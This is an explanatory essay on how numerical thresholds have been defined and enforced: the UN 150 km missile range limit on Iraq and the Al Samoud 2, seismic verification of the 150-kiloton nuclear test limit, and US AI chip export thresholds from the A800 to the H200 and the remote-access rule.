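After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 prohibited Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km. The Council was worried about Iraq's ability to hit its neighbours, and the range limit restricted that ability directly. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked in Iraq to enforce the limit until they withdrew in December 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections in November 2002.

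The Scud-B, which could fly about 300 km, and Iraq's modified version, the Al Hussein, which could fly about 600 km, were easy to judge. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) says that a missile with a range close to the limit needed expert judgement. This was necessary because a missile has no single range.

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in its flight and coasts the rest of the way, like a thrown stone. If one ignores the air, the curve of the Earth and the distance covered while the engine is burning, the range is

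range = v² × sin(2θ) ÷ g

where v is the speed when the engine stops, θ is the angle of the path above the horizontal at that moment, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The best angle is 45 degrees, and a steeper or flatter shot lands shorter. At the best angle a range of 150 km takes a speed of about 1,210 metres per second. A range of 183 km takes about 1,340, which is only a tenth faster.

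The speed depends on how much of the missile is fuel:

v = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the engine stops)

Take an imaginary missile that weighs 600 kg empty and carries a 400 kg warhead and 1,000 kg of fuel. It weighs 2,000 kg at launch and 1,000 kg once the fuel is burned. A 200 kg warhead raises the ratio of these masses from 2 to 2.25, so the missile ends up 17 per cent faster and flies about 37 per cent further. With the original warhead but only 800 kg of fuel, it flies 28 per cent less far than at first. If the first version has a range of 150 km, the lighter warhead increases that to about 205 km, and the smaller fuel load reduces it to 108 km. Gravity and drag during the burn would change these figures, but the effect is large. Iraq used this effect to make the Al Hussein from the Scud. According to the Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons programmes, extra fuel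 and a lighter payload increased the Scud's range from 280 km to 600 km.

A range limit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies conditions such as payload and fuel load. Iraq made use of this in the early 1990s, when it secretly developed the G-1 missile. It later told inspectors that the G-1 stayed within the permitted range with a 450 kg warhead and a reduced load of fuel. According to UNMOVIC (2003), Iraq never installed the smaller fuel tanks that were supposed to limit the range, and even with them the missile would have exceeded the limit if it carried a lighter warhead. The monitoring plan that the Security Council approved in Resolution 715 had closed part of this gap by covering any system capable of exceeding 150 km "regardless of payload". This rule was harder to apply to a missile still in development, because engineers could change the payload, the fuel or the engine's burn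 time after inspectors had watched a test.

### A limit on diameter to back up the limit on range

UNSCOM dealt with this by adding limits on what inspectors could measure. In a 1994 letter, its chairman directed Iraq to keep the diameter of liquid-fuelled missiles below 600 mm. A missile's diameter does not change with the weather or the weight of its warhead, and it restricts how much fuel fits into a missile of a given length. Other rules prohibited certain tests of the engine from the SA-2, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile that Iraq was adapting to hit targets on the ground. In 1997, a second letter barred Iraq from using that engine in any ballistic missile.

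Iraq never formally accepted the extra restrictions, but UNMOVIC found that it built no missiles that would have violated them while inspectors were present. It did build up to the limits. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and other weapons threats, reports that Iraqi technicians had wanted a 750 mm airframe to fix problems with stability in flight, but settled on a 600 mm design after the 1994 rule. The inspectors also limited solid-propellant mixers to 210 litres. Iraq built several new mixers that complied and filled larger motors in several batches, using five for the Al Fatah missile, which had a stated range of 144 km. This was legal, though UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) notes that the quality of such motors suffered.

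### The Al Samoud 2

While the inspectors were away, Iraq went back to the wider airframe. The earlier Al Samoud, a liquid-fuelled missile with an SA-2 engine, was 500 mm in diameter. By Iraq's account, engineers began widening it in June 2001 to 760 mm, well over the 1994 limit, and the new version became the Al Samoud 2. Its cross-section is about 2.3 times as large, which leaves room for much more fuel per metre of length.

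An Iraqi engineer told inspectors that the new shape was more stable, which is believable given the trouble NTI describes. UNMOVIC pointed out that the wider body would also hold two SA-2 engines side by side. With longer tanks, this could have produced a missile of considerably greater range, but UNMOVIC's inspectors found no evidence that Iraq was attempting it.

In December 2002 Iraq declared its flight tests, including those that exceeded the 150 km limit. UNMOVIC's working document of March 2003 counts 23 tests of the Al Samoud 2, of which 13 exceeded the limit and the longest reached 183 km. The press reported 13 of 40, a figure that *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits* attributes to what Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told diplomats in January. The March figure is probably better because it comes from a detailed written account. On either count, most of the violations were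 small, and the longest flight exceeded the limit by 22 per cent.

Iraq argued that the test missiles exceeded the limit because of their guidance and payload, and that the missile would stay within it when used by its army. A light test missile would fly further, as the arithmetic above shows. But Iraq's argument implies that the same missile could exceed 150 km with less on board, and the monitoring plan applied regardless of payload.

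UNMOVIC put the question to a panel of missile experts in New York on 10 and 11 February 2003. According to UNMOVIC's *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003), they came from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States, and the Russian nominee was unable to attend. They used technical data that Iraq had supplied to calculate what the missile could do, rather than how far particular missiles had flown. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council*, reported their unanimous conclusion that both declared variants could exceed 150 km. UNMOVIC called the missiles "inherently capable" of doing so. Neither document sets out the calculation, so an outsider could not have checked it. But the experts' unanimity is more persuasive because their governments disagreed bitterly about invading Iraq. They also held back from a verdict on the Al Fatah,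 which had flown too far in some tests as well, and asked for more data.

On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March. Blix told the Council on 7 March, in remarks published by the Acronym Institute, that Iraq had tried to persuade him the missiles were legal but had since accepted their destruction. According to a joint statement on the website of the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear agency, Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads under supervision by 17 March. The work was unfinished when the inspectors left and the invasion began. A later UNMOVIC report counted 25 remaining missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Together with the 72 destroyed, that seems inconsistent with Iraq's declaration that it had made only 76.

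The extra 33 km had some military value, though perhaps not much. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, noted that even a missile with a range of 150 km could have hit targets throughout Kuwait if Iraq moved its launchers into the southern no-fly zone. The longer range would have made the launchers easier to protect. The case was more impressive as a test of whether inspectors could enforce a numerical limit, because Iraq disputed the margin but still gave up most of a missile force that it had already begun delivering to its army.

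### The 300 km and 500 kg line

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which dates from April 1987, is a voluntary arrangement in which 35 countries restrain their exports of missiles and missile technology (Arms Control Association, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*). Complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km belong to Category I, to which members apply what the MTCR calls the "greatest restraint". Systems that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload belong to Category II, and governments have more freedom to approve their sale.

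MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) states the conditions that Resolution 687 left out. Range is the distance the system can travel with a full load of fuel, on the trajectory that takes it furthest, in a standard atmosphere with no wind. Limits from the operator's rules or radio links don't count. Under this definition, Iraq could not have used the G-1's reduced fuel load as a defence. The annex also takes more than two pages to define which parts of a missile, drone or space rocket belong to the payload, including the brackets that hold the munitions. A limit on an AI model's test score would need similar conditions, such as which tools the model may use and how much computation it may use for each answer.

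A buyer can trade payload for range, so under the annex governments are supposed to account for this when they review a sale. Otherwise a missile that carried 800 kg for 280 km would fall below the range limit, even though it might well exceed that limit with a 500 kg warhead.

Even so, manufacturers have aimed to stay just under the limits. Russia has offered an export version of its Iskander ballistic missile with an advertised range slightly under 300 km, and the makers of the BrahMos, an Indian-Russian cruise missile, also advertised a range slightly under 300 km. Staying under the range limit helps an exporter more than staying under the payload limit. A ballistic missile that carries less than 500 kg but flies 300 km only moves from Category I to Category II, whereas one that cannot fly 300 km is on neither list of complete rockets, although many of its parts are still listed. Under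 the annex's definition, the advertised range doesn't determine a missile's category, but the MTCR has no inspectors and no panel like UNMOVIC's, so the government that decides whether a missile exceeds the limits is usually that of the country that wants to sell it.

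## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any nuclear weapon with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT and more than eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country could measure its own tests closely, but for most of the limit's life it had to infer the other's yields from vibrations that reached instruments thousands of kilometres away. It had neither the other's technical data nor people on the ground, whereas UNMOVIC's experts had both in Iraq when they judged the Al Samoud 2.

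A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, leaving only underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a further agreement ready for President Nixon's visit in the summer of 1974, partly to support détente. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, describes how they told their delegations to leave the limit blank in the text for Nixon and Brezhnev to settle in person. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, both countries had run many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s, and the limit mattered because it kept them from testing larger warheads, which affected whether either could launch a successful first strike.

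Under a protocol to the treaty, each country would test only at named sites, describe their geology, report the coordinates of each test afterwards, and give the yields of a few explosions so that the other could calibrate its instruments. The protocol would take effect only when both countries ratified the treaty, and neither did for over 16 years. The United States first waited for a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which the two countries signed in 1976. The Senate then held back, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Ratification would have given the United States some of the data it lacked, although the treaty provided no way to check the yields the Soviet Union reported. In the meantime both governments said they would observe the limit.

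### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out a shock wave that crushes the nearby rock and weakens, further out, into ordinary seismic waves. The fastest are P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth by squeezing and stretching the rock, much as sound travels through air. A seismologist measures the P wave on a recording and calculates

m = log(A ÷ T) + B

where A is the height of the largest swing in nanometres, T is the time in seconds that one swing takes, and B corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so an increase of one unit in m means waves ten times as large. The average over many stations is the magnitude of the explosion. To get from there to the yield, Y, in kilotons, seismologists use a second formula:

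m = a + b log Y

Seismologists find a and b by plotting magnitude against yield for explosions whose yields they already know. In the 1970s American seismologists knew the yields of American tests, mostly in Nevada, and of some French tests in the Sahara, but of hardly any Soviet tests.

This was a problem because the ground under Nevada is unusual. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that the rock deep below the Nevada site is hot and perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a higher seismic magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, a difference seismologists call the bias.

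Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published constants for both sites. For Semipalatinsk a is 4.45 and b is 0.75, and for Nevada a is 3.92 and b is 0.81. Suppose instruments around the world record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.1.

With the Semipalatinsk constants: log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.20, so Y is about 158 kilotons.

With the Nevada constants: log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, so Y is about 491 kilotons.

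The first calculation puts the test about 5 per cent over the limit, well within the error of the method, while the second puts it at more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk constants come from a summary published in 1992, after the Soviet site had closed, so nobody could have settled the matter this neatly in the 1980s. More recent work supports using separate constants for the site. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, derived a new formula for part of Semipalatinsk and found that it fitted very well with yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

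### The charge of "likely" violations

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty. Critics of the Soviet record pointed out that several tests at Semipalatinsk had produced much larger P waves than American tests of 150 kilotons. They also noted that the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests there rose after the limit took effect, from about 5.8 in 1976 to 6.2 within a few years, which might mean that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit at first and then abandoned it.

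The strength of the first argument depended on the bias. American researchers had shown in the early 1970s that a bias existed, and in 1977 the government accepted a correction of 0.2, according to Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, who thought the evidence even then pointed to at least 0.40. Jack Evernden had done some of the early research, so he was defending his own work, but the formula he and Marsh give for Nevada shows how much was at stake. It is log Y = 1.25m − 4.95, and one subtracts the bias from the magnitude before using it. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, the formula gives:

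| Bias correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | about 175 kilotons |

An error of only 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

Seismologists could check the bias with surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and mostly miss the hot rock. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, yields estimated from P waves were three to four times as high as those estimated from surface waves. The estimates agreed with corrections of about 0.35 for the Soviet Union's Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. The speed of P waves under Semipalatinsk also pointed to 0.45. Even with the correction, Evernden and Marsh estimated that the largest tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected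 that the excess came from the rock or from small errors in the curve, but they hadn't shown this.

Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and his colleagues got a lower figure. Using a correction of 0.35 and somewhat different data, they estimated from P waves alone that the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk from 1976 to 1986 averaged about 153 kilotons. When they added surface waves where they could, the average was 150 and the highest estimate was 161. The Office of Technology Assessment relied on these results in its report, and Sykes sat on its advisory panel, but others had reached a similar view. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to be lenient towards the Soviet Union, found no evidence of cheating.

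The Office of Technology Assessment applied the same method to both countries' tests. With a bias below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 and about the same number of American tests measured above 150 kilotons. This would be expected if both countries were testing up to the limit, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly above it.

The argument from the growth in Soviet tests was weaker, because it assumed that the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit in the first two years. A similar rise had occurred at Semipalatinsk in the two years before the treaty. Some seismologists thought that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

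By then the government was changing its position. It had raised the correction several times over the decade, on the repeated advice of panels of seismologists. Critics of the original 0.2 figure thought it was too small, which would have made American estimates of Soviet yields too high and led to false accusations. A correction that was too large could have hidden real violations by making the estimates too low.

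### What a factor of two means

In 1987 the Department of Defense told senators that seismic estimates were uncertain by "about a factor of two". There was a 95 per cent probability that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons had really been between 75 and 300 kilotons. This sounded as if the Soviet Union could test at twice the limit without much risk.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought this badly misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less was under 1 in 40. The chance that two such tests would both do so was about 1 in 1,600, and for three it was about 1 in 64,000. A country that cheated repeatedly would almost certainly produce at least one estimate far above the limit. The same measurement error could make an honest country look guilty. If it carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, the chance that at least one would measure 225 or more would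 be 92 per cent.

These odds assume that the errors are random. An error in the bias would affect every test in the same direction, and a country that knew its rival was underestimating its tests could exceed the limit by that amount every time. This was the administration's best argument. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted it but answered that calibrating the test site would remove most of this kind of error.

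The study compared the problem to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police don't issue a ticket when their radar shows 58.7, which corresponds to a measurement of 160 kilotons, but they do above 65. By that standard, an estimate of 180 to 190 kilotons would mean a violation had probably taken place. A country still couldn't safely test at that level, because such a test might well measure over 200.

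### One or two slight breaches a year

Even if instruments had measured yields perfectly, a government could have exceeded the limit by accident, because designers can't predict the exact yield of a new device. A test planned for 140 kilotons might produce 155. Soviet negotiators raised the idea of an understanding about such mistakes in the spring of 1974, and the two sides discussed it that autumn and again in 1976.

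In an understanding reproduced by FAS, both sides promised to make every effort to comply and agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would examine each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to get around the treaty, and it published the understanding when the treaty went to the Senate in July 1976.

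The understanding did not define "slight", and it covered errors in predicting yields, not errors in measuring them, though an outside observer couldn't easily tell the two apart. The Office of Technology Assessment conceded that a country could abuse the allowance by risking one or two tests a little over the limit and calling them accidents. It thought the threshold should therefore be set at a level where a small excess would gain the country little. Without an allowance, a government that wanted to be sure of complying would have had to aim well below 150 kilotons, and any test that accidentally exceeded the limit could have caused a diplomatic crisis.

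### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and shorts the cable, and equipment on the surface records how fast this happens. A larger explosion drives the shock wave faster, so engineers who know the properties of the rock can work out the yield. Supporters claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

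CORRTEX required foreign technicians at the site for each test. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that they needed to come only once or twice. If CORRTEX measured the true yields of a few explosions, seismologists could use those to calibrate their own method, which would then also be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office also noted that a factor of two had been considered good enough in 1974, under a looser definition, and that this would be about 2.5 by later standards. Many people believed that the administration had adopted the 1.3 standard only because CORRTEX could meet it.

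In July 1987 Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure Soviet tests with both methods, in return for the same access in Nevada. The offer was some evidence of past compliance, because a calibration would also apply to recordings of earlier tests. The exchange took place in 1988 as the Joint Verification Experiment. On 14 September the Soviet Union set off its explosion at Semipalatinsk with American scientists present. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used two kinds of seismic wave and calibration curves from earlier work to estimate the explosion's yield at 113 kilotons, and compared this with the on-site measurement.

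Calibration of this kind worked best over small areas. Ringdal (1989) checked magnitudes recorded in Norway against Soviet figures for yield. He concluded that one type of surface wave could give very accurate estimates, but found that the bias differed between the north-eastern and south-western parts of the same Soviet testing area. A single calibration explosion would therefore not have been enough for the whole site. OpenAI's proposed common limits on prediction error would need similar calibration between developers.

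In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol. Each side could use on-site methods such as CORRTEX to measure the other's tests if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and could send inspectors if it was above 35 kilotons. Seismic monitoring would continue. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990. Semipalatinsk closed the following year, which left little to measure there under the new rules.

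### Did tests cluster below the limit?

Both countries seem to have observed the limit while testing close to it. The United States carried out a series of large tests just before the limit took effect in March 1976, and Evernden and Marsh found no American tests above 150 kilotons after that. Sykes and his colleagues estimated the yields of six Soviet explosions at between 140 and 161 kilotons, a narrow range for devices that must have served different purposes. Statistical studies at Livermore also concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit, with a best estimate consistent with 150 kilotons.

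Most tests were much smaller, however. A thermonuclear weapon has a first stage, the primary, whose explosion sets off a larger second stage. Evernden and Marsh inferred that primaries had yields of roughly 10 to 30 kilotons, and found that tests of around that size were common in both countries. Richard Wagner, a Pentagon official, told Congress that the United States could test a primary below the threshold, alone or with an altered second stage, and still be reasonably sure that the weapon would work at full yield. That meant the limit did not stop either country from developing larger warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the limit hadn't reduced the number of tests or prevented new types of weapon.

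Such an imprecise limit lasted partly because neither country gave up much by observing it or would have gained much by breaking it slightly. Evernden and Marsh thought that the Soviet Union would get no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Both countries also tested many times, so observers could judge a long series of estimates instead of relying on any single one. An equally imprecise limit would be weaker if it covered something a country needs to do only once, or if a small excess were worth a great deal.

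The Office of Technology Assessment suggested lowering the limit in stages as measurement improved. The two countries could start with a limit of 10 kilotons, which almost all experts thought they could monitor. They could then build a network of seismic stations good enough to monitor a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons, and lower the threshold at periodic reviews once they had seen how well the network worked. They never tried this, and the limit stayed at 150 kilotons until both countries stopped testing in the early 1990s.

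## Performance thresholds in United States chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of the fastest AI chips to China, and for most of that time its policy has been to refuse nearly every application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides how fast a chip can be before the requirement applies. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, can still build chips of any speed for customers in the United States. The rules also cover many chips made in foreign factories with American technology.

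China had no say in the thresholds, and BIS can change them in weeks. In that respect the rules are closer to the limits the Security Council imposed on Iraq's missiles than to a treaty. But the rules bind the sellers, who have a strong commercial reason to offer China the best chip allowed.

BIS (2022) justified the export controls by saying that advanced chips and supercomputers improve data processing and analysis, including through AI. A year later, it listed the uses that worried it, such as designing weapons of mass destruction, guiding hypersonic missiles and speeding up military decisions.

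### Earlier limits on computers

Western governments limited computer exports by speed long before the current chip rules. During the Cold War they coordinated the controls through a committee called COCOM, which closed in March 1994. In the 1990s the United States rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", the speed a machine would reach in theory with all its processors busy, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second.

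Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as powerful enough to be subject to the export controls. Successive administrations raised the threshold several times so that companies could keep selling these computers abroad. Buyers could also link several legal computers together, which made a limit on any single one less useful.

A later version of the measure is still in force. According to a public comment in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its threshold was about to rise from 29 to 70 trillion weighted operations per second.

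The chip rules reflected a different policy, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described in September 2022. He said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, and would now aim for the largest lead it could get. A government with that aim has no reason to raise a limit just because chips in the rest of the world have passed it.

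### Total processing performance

The October 2022 rule caught a chip only if it met two tests. The first was about speed. BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits (binary digits) in the numbers it was working on, and set the limit at 4,800. Companies complained that the rule didn't define "operation" and that the industry had no agreed meaning for it. In 2023 BIS conceded the point and replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP), keeping the limit at 4,800:

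TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bits in each number)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so it counts as two operations. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on multiply-accumulates. The formula includes the number of bits because a chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Without this correction, a company could double or halve a chip's score by choosing a different bit length. If the scores at different bit lengths still differ, the highest counts.

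Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when the rules were new, performs about 500 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

With 16-bit numbers: 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000.

With 8-bit numbers: 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000.

The H100 therefore scores more than three times the limit. Its score is consistent with TechCrunch's calculation, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP is the computing power of about 750 H100s.

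An engineer can calculate TPP from a chip's design without running the chip, so BIS avoids the kind of dispute that seismologists had over Soviet nuclear tests. But TPP is a theoretical peak that chips rarely reach in practice, and it doesn't measure how fast data reaches the part of the chip that does the arithmetic.

The second test covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting memory chips, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep sending each other partial results. If the connections are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

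### The A800 and H800

The rule applied only to chips that met both tests, so a maker could avoid it by designing a chip that failed either one. Within about a month, Nvidia had the A800 ready, a version of its A100 chip with the connection slowed to below 600 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a version of the H100 slowed in the same way. Both kept essentially all of the original chip's speed on the short numbers that AI uses, so the H800 also scored about 16,000 but was still legal to export.

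The slower connection lengthened training more when chips spent more of their time waiting for each other. If a chip calculates for 80 of every 100 seconds of training and exchanges data for the other 20, halving the connection speed doubles the exchange to 40 seconds and makes the run 20 per cent longer. Programmers can reduce the delay by having chips calculate while they exchange data, or by sending less data.

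The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s. Its engineers reported that they had set aside some of each chip's processing units to manage traffic between chips. Working around the restriction took some hardware and effort, but they still trained a very good model.

BIS similarly wrote in 2023 that some chips the original rule did not cover "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to covered chips.

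### Why BIS added performance density

BIS (2023) announced in October of that year that it was removing the interconnect test, citing public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of how the first rule had worked. In a reply to a commenter in the text of the new rule, BIS says it is keeping the test, but the new limits don't contain it.

Removing the test made every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more subject to a licence, including the A800 and H800. It left another way round. A company could sell China a larger number of small chips, each just under 4,800, which together would equal the restricted ones. BIS therefore added a second measure:

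performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Only silicon made with advanced manufacturing processes counts towards the area, so a designer can't dilute the figure with cheap, old-fashioned silicon.

A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4,700 and an area of 400 square millimetres would have a density of 11.75, about twice the new limit of 5.92. Four of them would have more computing power than an H100. To get under the limit with the same TPP, the designer would have to increase the area to about 795 square millimetres, close to the size of the largest data-centre chips. The buyer would then pay for about twice as much silicon and get no more speed.

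The 2023 rule also created a middle tier for weaker chips. For data-centre chips sold to China, the limits were:

| TPP and performance density | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density | Apply for a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS, and sell if it raised no objection within 25 days |
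| TPP from 1,600 to below 4,800, with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS, and sell if it raised no objection within 25 days |
| Anything below these limits | Neither |

The top tier worked almost as a hard cap and the middle tier as a trigger.

Gaming chips needed separate treatment because they do similar arithmetic to AI chips. BIS exempted chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, and required only a notification for those above it. The same chip could therefore have a different legal status depending on how its maker sold it. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a slightly slower version of its best graphics card, with a TPP just under 4,800.

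BIS announced these changes about a year after the first rule came into force, and they took effect a month later. It had received 43 sets of comments but did not need anyone's consent. It defended giving short notice by arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

### The H20

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). A chip of about 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 3, which is above the lower density limit of 1.6 that the table shows for a TPP of 2,400 or more. Just below 2,400, that limit rises to 3.2, so a chip of the same size needs neither a licence nor a notification. The H20's TPP is just under 2,400, about 15 per cent of the H100's.

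This cut was much deeper than the H800's. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the rated computing performance of one H100, and would have to house, power and connect all of them.

But TPP and density don't measure memory, and the new rule no longer limited connections between chips. The H20 had more and faster memory than the original H100, and an equally fast connection to other chips. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each new token. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, one user can't get more than 50 tokens per second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Serving many users at once uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity, but memory often remains the bottleneck. The H20 was therefore good for inference, though poor for training, at a time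 when reasoning models were making inference much more important.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, so the government was again restricting interconnect bandwidth, which BIS had dropped from its test in 2023. Three months later, according to Becher, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

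### The H200 and rented chips

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory. Both chips have a TPP of about 16,000, more than six times the H20's. Nvidia had spent three years redesigning chips to fit the limits, and the government was now prepared to allow sales of the H200, which exceeded them by a factor of three.

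BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. It began to consider applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, and defined the class partly by memory speed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what its maker shipped to American customers, and the sales could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to those customers. A third party in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25 per cent tariff applied when they entered the United States on the way to China. The first condition limits quantity, which the chip rules had not previously done.

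Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was limiting imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips, but in August it began to admit H200s case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each buyer's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

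On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H20 and H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At the end of 2026, American rules allow the sale of H200s under licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping them and the Chinese government restricts their entry.

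Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A commenter warned BIS about this after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering a response. In November, BIS (2026) published a rule to stop anyone getting round the existing limits "through remote computing arrangements". Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also covers linked data centres that share work, and that it can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To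 Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier also needs a licence if someone uses the remote access to train models for Chinese companies.

This turns a measure of one chip into a measure of a whole computing cluster. The limit equals 750 H100s or about 5,000 H20s. At their theoretical peak, 750 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second and would take about five months to reach the European Union's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would take considerably longer. A company could still rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, but chips split up this way are more useful for serving customers than for training one large model. To enforce the rule, BIS depends on data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

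### Did the thresholds work?

The case that the thresholds failed is strongest for the first year, when Nvidia reduced one specification and Chinese companies could buy chips with three times the permitted TPP. The H20 then showed that BIS had chosen its parameters with training in mind and left inference largely unrestricted. BIS announced its revision about a year after the first rule and required a licence for the H20 about eighteen months after that, and sales continued in the meantime. The market had outgrown the older computer limits, whereas Nvidia designed products to the chip limits, much as navies had built cruisers to 10,000 tons. Later limits on AI will have to account for the same behaviour.

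Another criticism is that the limits gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that this might happen. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made the same argument for years, though he had an obvious interest in selling to China. James judged in August that the H200 had arrived too late because domestic chips already dominated the market. But Beijing's import restrictions were partly responsible for that dominance, and Chinese companies applied for H200s in large numbers when they could.

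That demand is also evidence that the controls constrained buyers, who would have had little reason to want H200s if H20s or Chinese chips had met all their needs. The 2023 thresholds cut the arithmetic speed of the best chip on legal sale by about 85 per cent. Nvidia could not recover that speed through better design within the rules, and could only improve features the rules did not limit.

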